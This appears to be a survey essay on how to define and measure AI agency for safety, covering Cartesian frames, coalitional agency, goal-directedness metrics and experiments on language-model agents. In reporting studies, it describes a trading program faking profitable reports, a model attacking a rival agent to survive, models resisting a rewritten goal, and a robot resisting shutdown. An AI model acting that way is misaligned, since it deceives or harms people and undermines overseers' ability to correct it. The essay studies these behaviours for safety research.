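Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames defines *subagents* without using utilities. One agent is a subagent of another if its option, together with something it doesn't control, determines the other agent's option. For example, if Ann controls the valve of the gas grill and Ben controls the igniter, their choices together determine what the team does, so each is a subagent of the team. The definition also covers commitments. Someone who has promised to stay at home on Fridays is a subagent of the person she was before the promise, because each of her remaining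 options was already an option then.

This describes how a part's options relate to the whole's options, but it doesn't show which wholes are agents. Any two people's options can be combined, so the two strangers with umbrellas form a team in the same sense as Ann and Ben.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo looks instead at how the parts reach their decisions. In his account of coalitional agency, a large agent consists of smaller ones that have their own goals and cooperate through a procedure such as bargaining or voting. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if the members of a group and the group itself all maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. But if a group adds up the utilities its members report, they have a reason to exaggerate. Ngo therefore favours procedures that give members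 a reason to be honest, even if the coalition doesn't maximise any single utility function.

In the voting experiments, Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting gives citizens a reason to report honestly and makes the country a utility maximiser. Median voting also gives these citizens no reason to misreport their favourite level, but the country only roughly resembles the utility maximiser that the researchers fitted to it. A coalitional account can count both countries as agents because each country's citizens decide through a shared procedure, and it can exclude the two strangers because they have no such procedure.

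Bargaining explains what unites several choices better than a shared utility does, since members of a team often want different things. But it assumes that the members already have goals of their own. It can explain how citizens make up an agent such as a country, and perhaps how competing drives make up a person, but the smallest members have no parts that could bargain, so something else has to make them agents.

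## What must a definition of agency capture to be useful in designing AI?

A company that supervises AI agents more closely than its other software has to decide which programs are agents. A useful definition must exclude some programs, because one that covered everything, even spreadsheets, wouldn't help supervisors decide where to spend their time. It must also work when a program's goal is unknown, because an unexpected goal is one of the main things supervisors are looking for. For example, a trading program told to make money may have learned to produce reports that look profitable instead.

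Designers have to model people as well as machines. An assistant that learns what its users want from their choices will meet people whose choices change from one day to the next. If the definition of agency excluded these people, the assistant would have to treat them as things to predict but not to serve.

When an AI agent deletes the wrong files, engineers need to know what to repair. The same language model may run in a chat window and inside a program that gives it a memory and access to a hard disk. The fault may lie in the model, in the process that trained it or in the software around it, and retraining the model won't fix the software. A useful definition of agency should therefore apply to each of the three separately. It should also rely on experiments that engineers can carry out, such as running a program a thousand times in a simulation where its actions have different effects,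 rather than on a list of every possible history of a data centre, which they can't produce.

Someone who wants to make a system less agentic needs a definition that allows degrees, since a yes-or-no answer wouldn't show whether limiting the system's plans had helped. Predicting harm also requires knowing which effects the system is trying to produce. If a cleaning robot knocks over a vase by accident, it needs better sensors. But if it knocks over vases because it is rewarded for sweeping up, it needs different training, and better sensors would make the problem worse.

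### Definitions by parts and by goals

Engineers who need a definition now can define agents by their parts. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, look for AI agents that employees have installed on office computers without permission. They define an agent as software that reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools such as a command line or a browser. This definition excludes a chatbot that only answers, because it has no such loop, but it may include a script of a few dozen lines.

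They argue that you can't tell whether a program is an agent from the pattern of its processes and connections, because every agent has a possible *behavioural twin*, the same program connected to a service that isn't a language model. They tested detectors on one workstation with 12 artificial agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless programs, and repeated the test five times. Two rules that used only behaviour flagged every twin. Their own detector, which also checks the identity of the remote service, flagged no twins and found every agent in most of the runs, but it caught an intermittently active agent in only about one scan in three.

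This definition is suitable for making an inventory of agents, but it leaves out what an agent is trying to achieve. A loop in which a model adds one line to a poem every hour counts as an agent just as much as a loop that trades shares.

Two proposals from 2026 define agents by goals instead. Foster contrasts an agent with a process, the unit in which an operating system runs a program: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". An operating system can limit how much memory a process uses, but it cannot represent whether continuing is worth the cost, so an agent may spend a lot of money on a trivial task. Foster therefore wants systems that tie an agent's budget and authority to its goal.

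Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, says an agent needs five elements: perception, standing commitments, constraints, feedback and a way of weighing what matters at the moment. A system that lacks any of them is not an agent, and agency comes in degrees above that minimum. Ferreira's example is an assistant that notices a critical warning from work, some messages about a school event, and an alert that its user hasn't moved for hours. If it interrupts the user three times, it has perceived everything correctly but still failed, because it also had to decide whether to act at all. If it deliberately stays silent instead, a log of its actions wouldn't show that choice, although stit theory's account of refraining can describe it.

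Foster and Ferreira offer specifications more than tests, and these specifications are most useful to people who are building an agent and giving it a goal themselves. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, prefer a profile to a single definition. They list seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of this. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef has a little, and so does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room.

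### How the proposals compare

The table scores the main proposals against what designers need.

| Definition | Leaves something out | Needs no known goal | Fits inconsistent people | Separates model, training and software | Affordable test | Allows degrees | Shows what a system is trying to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser of any utility function | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
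| System whose behaviour a goal predicts | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Choice function that satisfies α and β | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Stit theory | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Cartesian frames | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Causal test for adaptation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Patterns that act in a physical model | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
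| Language model, loop and tools | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Defining an agent as something that maximises a utility function passes two of the tests only because it rules nothing out, since everything maximises some utility function, even an inconsistent person. Measures of how well a goal predicts behaviour, such as maximum entropy goal-directedness, do much better, but somebody has to supply the candidate goals. A mouse that always flees the cheese can also score as highly as one that always finds it.

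Conditions α and β exclude the polite guest but count rainwater as an agent. The ranking they reveal shows what a chooser would take from a new menu, but finding it requires observing choices from many menus. Stit theory and Cartesian frames take the agent as given, so they describe rain as readily as a person. An engineer can still use frames to compare boundaries, such as the model alone and the model with its software, and see how much each one controls. Biehl and Polani's definition excludes some thermostats but includes a bit that never changes, and applying it requires comparing possible histories of the whole world. The engineers' definition by parts excludes both people and Go-playing programs.

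The causal test ties for the highest score with the measures of how well a goal predicts behaviour. Engineers can apply it without knowing a program's goal, by changing the effects of the program's actions in a simulation. But the result depends on which variables they include, and the basic test doesn't measure degrees of agency. It also identifies the outcome a system responds to without showing whether the system acts to increase or decrease it.

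### Skill and effort

The experiments on language models mostly begin with a goal that the experimenter has set. A poor result may then mean that a model is incapable or that it isn't trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

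$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi' \in \Pi_c} \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi'}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

$R_\pi$ is the total reward from the model's policy π, $\pi_0$ is a policy that acts at random, and $\Pi_c$ contains the policies with the model's level of ability. A score of 1 means the model uses its abilities fully, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

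One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model can measure each block as often as it likes, but the readings are noisy. The researchers first had each model estimate a single block's height as its only task, then simulated the towers it would have chosen with errors of that size. Suppose there are four blocks with random heights between 5 and 10 centimetres. A tower of two blocks picked at random averages 15 centimetres. If a model's measuring skill would let it average 16.8 and its towers average 16.2, it has gained 1.2 centimetres over random choice out of a possible 1.8, so its score is about 0.67.

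Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in the spring of 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. All the models measured less when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro took one reading of each block, wrote that it should probably take more, and went ahead anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness on the tasks that involved measuring, but no model clearly reached it. Adding "really go for it" to the instructions helped a little, and adding a remark that the answer didn't matter made the results worse. The models' order stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the models and not just the tasks.

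A low score doesn't show that a model has no goal, because the score covers only the goal in the instructions. Everitt and colleagues note that companies may train models to keep their answers short. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that goal.

A harder problem is that nobody can say exactly what the goal is, as *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues on conceptual grounds, without experiments. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or only the protein in it. An experimenter can swap in cream cheese to see whether the mouse still runs to it, but any result leaves finer distinctions open. The paper also imagines a mouse in a maze with no cheese, where wandering at random is as good as any other policy. In Everitt and colleagues' formula, the numerator and denominator would then both be zero, so the mouse would have no score.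 That seems the right result, since such a maze provides no evidence either way. The formula doesn't settle the finer distinctions, but a designer often doesn't need to settle them. To protect a server, it is enough to know that a program is trying to get the password, without knowing why.

### Telling a language model that things have changed

Animal psychologists have long used something like the adaptation test. In an *outcome devaluation* experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for instance by pairing it with an injection that makes the rat ill. If the rat then presses less, it was pressing for the food, but if it continues, it is acting from habit. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), rats tend to press for the food after moderate training and from habit after extensive training. Researchers also change which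 action earns the reward, and *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) explains that they count behaviour as goal-directed if it responds to either kind of change.

A language model's *weights*, the numbers fixed by its training, stay the same while people use it, but its behaviour changes with what it reads. As with the frozen program that reads a gauge, the result of the adaptation test depends on whether the engineer counts the model's instructions as an observation or as part of what sets its policy.

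These two choices describe two different systems. The weights alone don't adapt, but the weights together with the instructions may. A version with a memory might learn from its failures, without being told, that its actions now have different effects. A version still in training might change its weights. Engineers can test each arrangement separately, which helps them find what to repair.

They also need a control, because a model that changes its choice after reading new instructions may be responding to the wording instead of the consequences. In an experiment described in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted a model at 240 points in its reasoning about which move to make on a grid and added one sentence. When the sentence endorsed the move the model already favoured, the average probability of that move rose from 0.757 to 0.989. A neutral sentence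 that named no move still changed the favoured move in 9.6% of cases, although it changed nothing on the grid.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, changed the consequences of picking up a key. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model, find its way to a goal square on a grid that it could see in full. In one version a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key it needed in every run. In another version there was no door, so the key was useless, and the model picked it up in only 17% of runs. Its behaviour depended largely on whether the key was useful. But 75% of its wrong moves in the version without a door led towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from descriptions of games that keys are worth having. Like the overtrained rat, it seems to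 have acted partly from habit.

A model may also respond to consequences that its instructions don't mention. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), researchers told models to fetch treasure, and several models obeyed much less often when the route led through lethal poison. In another trial, two agents were running out of energy. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of runs, but in only 16.7% when the prompt presented the situation as a game. Five other models never attacked. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests there were few runs.

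An experiment can also change a system's goal rather than the effects of its actions. MacDermott and colleagues call a system's ability to take on a new goal its retargetability, and treat it as one of several dimensions of agency. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated fund where a model invests either for profit or to reduce emissions. After the model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote its original instructions to make minimising emissions the goal. GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit, while the version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched.

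Menon and colleagues also tested whether models would keep to a goal of making profit when messages urged them to care about emissions. All the newer models kept pursuing profit over 30 steps. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had drifted from the goal. Several continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini held consistently to the original goal. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) had already attributed most drift to models continuing the pattern of earlier behaviour. When one model takes over from another, the record of the earlier model's choices can matter more than the stated goal. The goal a model pursues therefore depends partly on the text it is reading, and engineers who test it with an empty history may get a misleading result.

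### Looking inside

Ngo argues that behaviour is not enough to define the kind of agency that matters for safety. Dennett's intentional stance helps only if we already have a good idea of a system's likely goals, as we do with a chess program but not with a neural network with a trillion parameters. A system may also be trying to do something and doing it badly. Ngo therefore proposes examining how a system thinks. On this view, a highly agentic system understands that it is part of the world, considers long plans, judges them by their outcomes and cares about large-scale effects. It also pursues a single plan consistently and revises it when circumstances change. Each trait comes in degrees, and a highly intelligent question-answering program might have none of them.

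A definition based on plans and wishes would exclude a stream that changes course around a dam, even though the stream passes the causal test. It would also separate what a system's training selected it to do from what the system wants. Insects, for example, maintain complex societies without understanding them. However, plans and wishes are difficult to find inside a neural network.

Arghal and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small network that reads a larger network's internal activity, to reconstruct the grid as GPT-OSS-20B represented it. The probe identified around 70% of the squares correctly. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, so the model may often have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate map. This is only weak evidence of the clumsy trying that Ngo has in mind, because with four possible moves, some would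 match a wrong map by chance, and the model's moves overall fitted the real grid better than the most likely reconstruction. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity to shift the goal or the agent's position, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once.

In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose using probes to control agency as well as measure it. They want separate adjustable controls for how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it works and how persistently it pursues its goals. Regulators could then limit each setting according to the system's use, and insurers could charge more for agents with higher settings. Boddy and Joseph have no measurements yet, and Arghal and colleagues' difficulty in changing behaviour by altering a model's internals suggests that agency may be harder to control than to measure.

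Behaviour and internal structure may be less separate in very capable systems. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if a system can pursue a wide enough range of goals, its policy determines a model of its environment, within some margin of error. In the proof, the system can succeed in two ways. It can take one action first and then make some event happen at most k times in n attempts, or it can take another action first and then make the event happen more than k times. Its first action reveals which result it expects, and varying k narrows down the probability it assigns to the event. As in Richens and Everitt's proof, the inference depends on knowing the goal, which here the experimenter sets.

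### Limiting options, and what a list of options leaves out

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, analyse agency to restrict it. They hold that agency is about choice and divide it into *intelligence*, *affordances* (the actions open to a system) and *goal-directedness*. Designers can limit each separately by keeping a system's knowledge narrow, giving it fewer actions, or letting it plan only a short way ahead.

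A definition based on options is most useful for limiting what a system can do, because it doesn't require anyone to know the system's goal. A locked door keeps out a burglar whether the burglar wants the silver or the paintings. But the list of options depends on how the system is described. A chatbot can only produce text, yet if its users run the code it writes, its options include whatever that code can do.

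Bengio and colleagues would rather build a system without goals. Their proposed *Scientist AI* would explain data and estimate probabilities, and it could check whether another AI's proposed action is likely to cause harm. Its training optimises an objective, so anyone who equates optimisation with agency would have to call the training process an agent, even if the finished system is not one.

The adaptation test suggests a way to check the finished system. Suppose that publishing an election forecast would sway voters. A system that chooses its forecast because of what publishing it would cause is adapting to the forecast's effects. Bengio and colleagues would have the Scientist AI forecast what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. If this works, changing how much its forecasts influence people won't change the forecasts, and the system won't count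 as an agent under the test, as its designers intend.

A list of options isn't enough to predict what a system with goals will do. Two e-mail assistants may both be able to send, delete and delay messages, but one tries to protect its user's time and the other tries to keep the user reading. The same Cartesian frame could describe both.

A goal also helps to predict behaviour that a list of past choices doesn't cover, as with the cook and the rebuilt grill. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives the example of a rat that sometimes wants a big yellow cheese and a small blue one, and sometimes the big yellow one and a small pink one. If it comes to want all three, its best route may differ from any combination of its two old routes.

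Experiments can recover some of this information. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines which effects an agent intends. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have no reason to prefer its action if another action were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, which also destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he wouldn't start the fire if he were going to get it anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. The definition also covers means. A robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to stay on, because it would stop resisting if it were certain to stay on anyway.

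This is close to what safety engineers need, but it can take many experiments. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look generous and to reduce her taxes, and no single benefit would be enough to make her give. An experimenter may therefore have to guarantee several outcomes together before her behaviour changes. With ten possible effects, there are 1,023 combinations to try. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) uses a less demanding procedure to judge a system's past behaviour. It scores agency and intention separately, and draws a conclusion about intention only if the agency score is high enough. If the evidence is unclear, it generates similar scenarios and scores those too.

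Ward and colleagues' behavioural version of the test works without knowing the system's utility function. The experimenter guarantees an outcome and watches whether the system still acts as before. But they show that the test identifies the system's intentions only if the system acts optimally under all the changes and adapts only to gain utility. GPT-OSS-20B, which sometimes goes after useless keys, meets neither condition.
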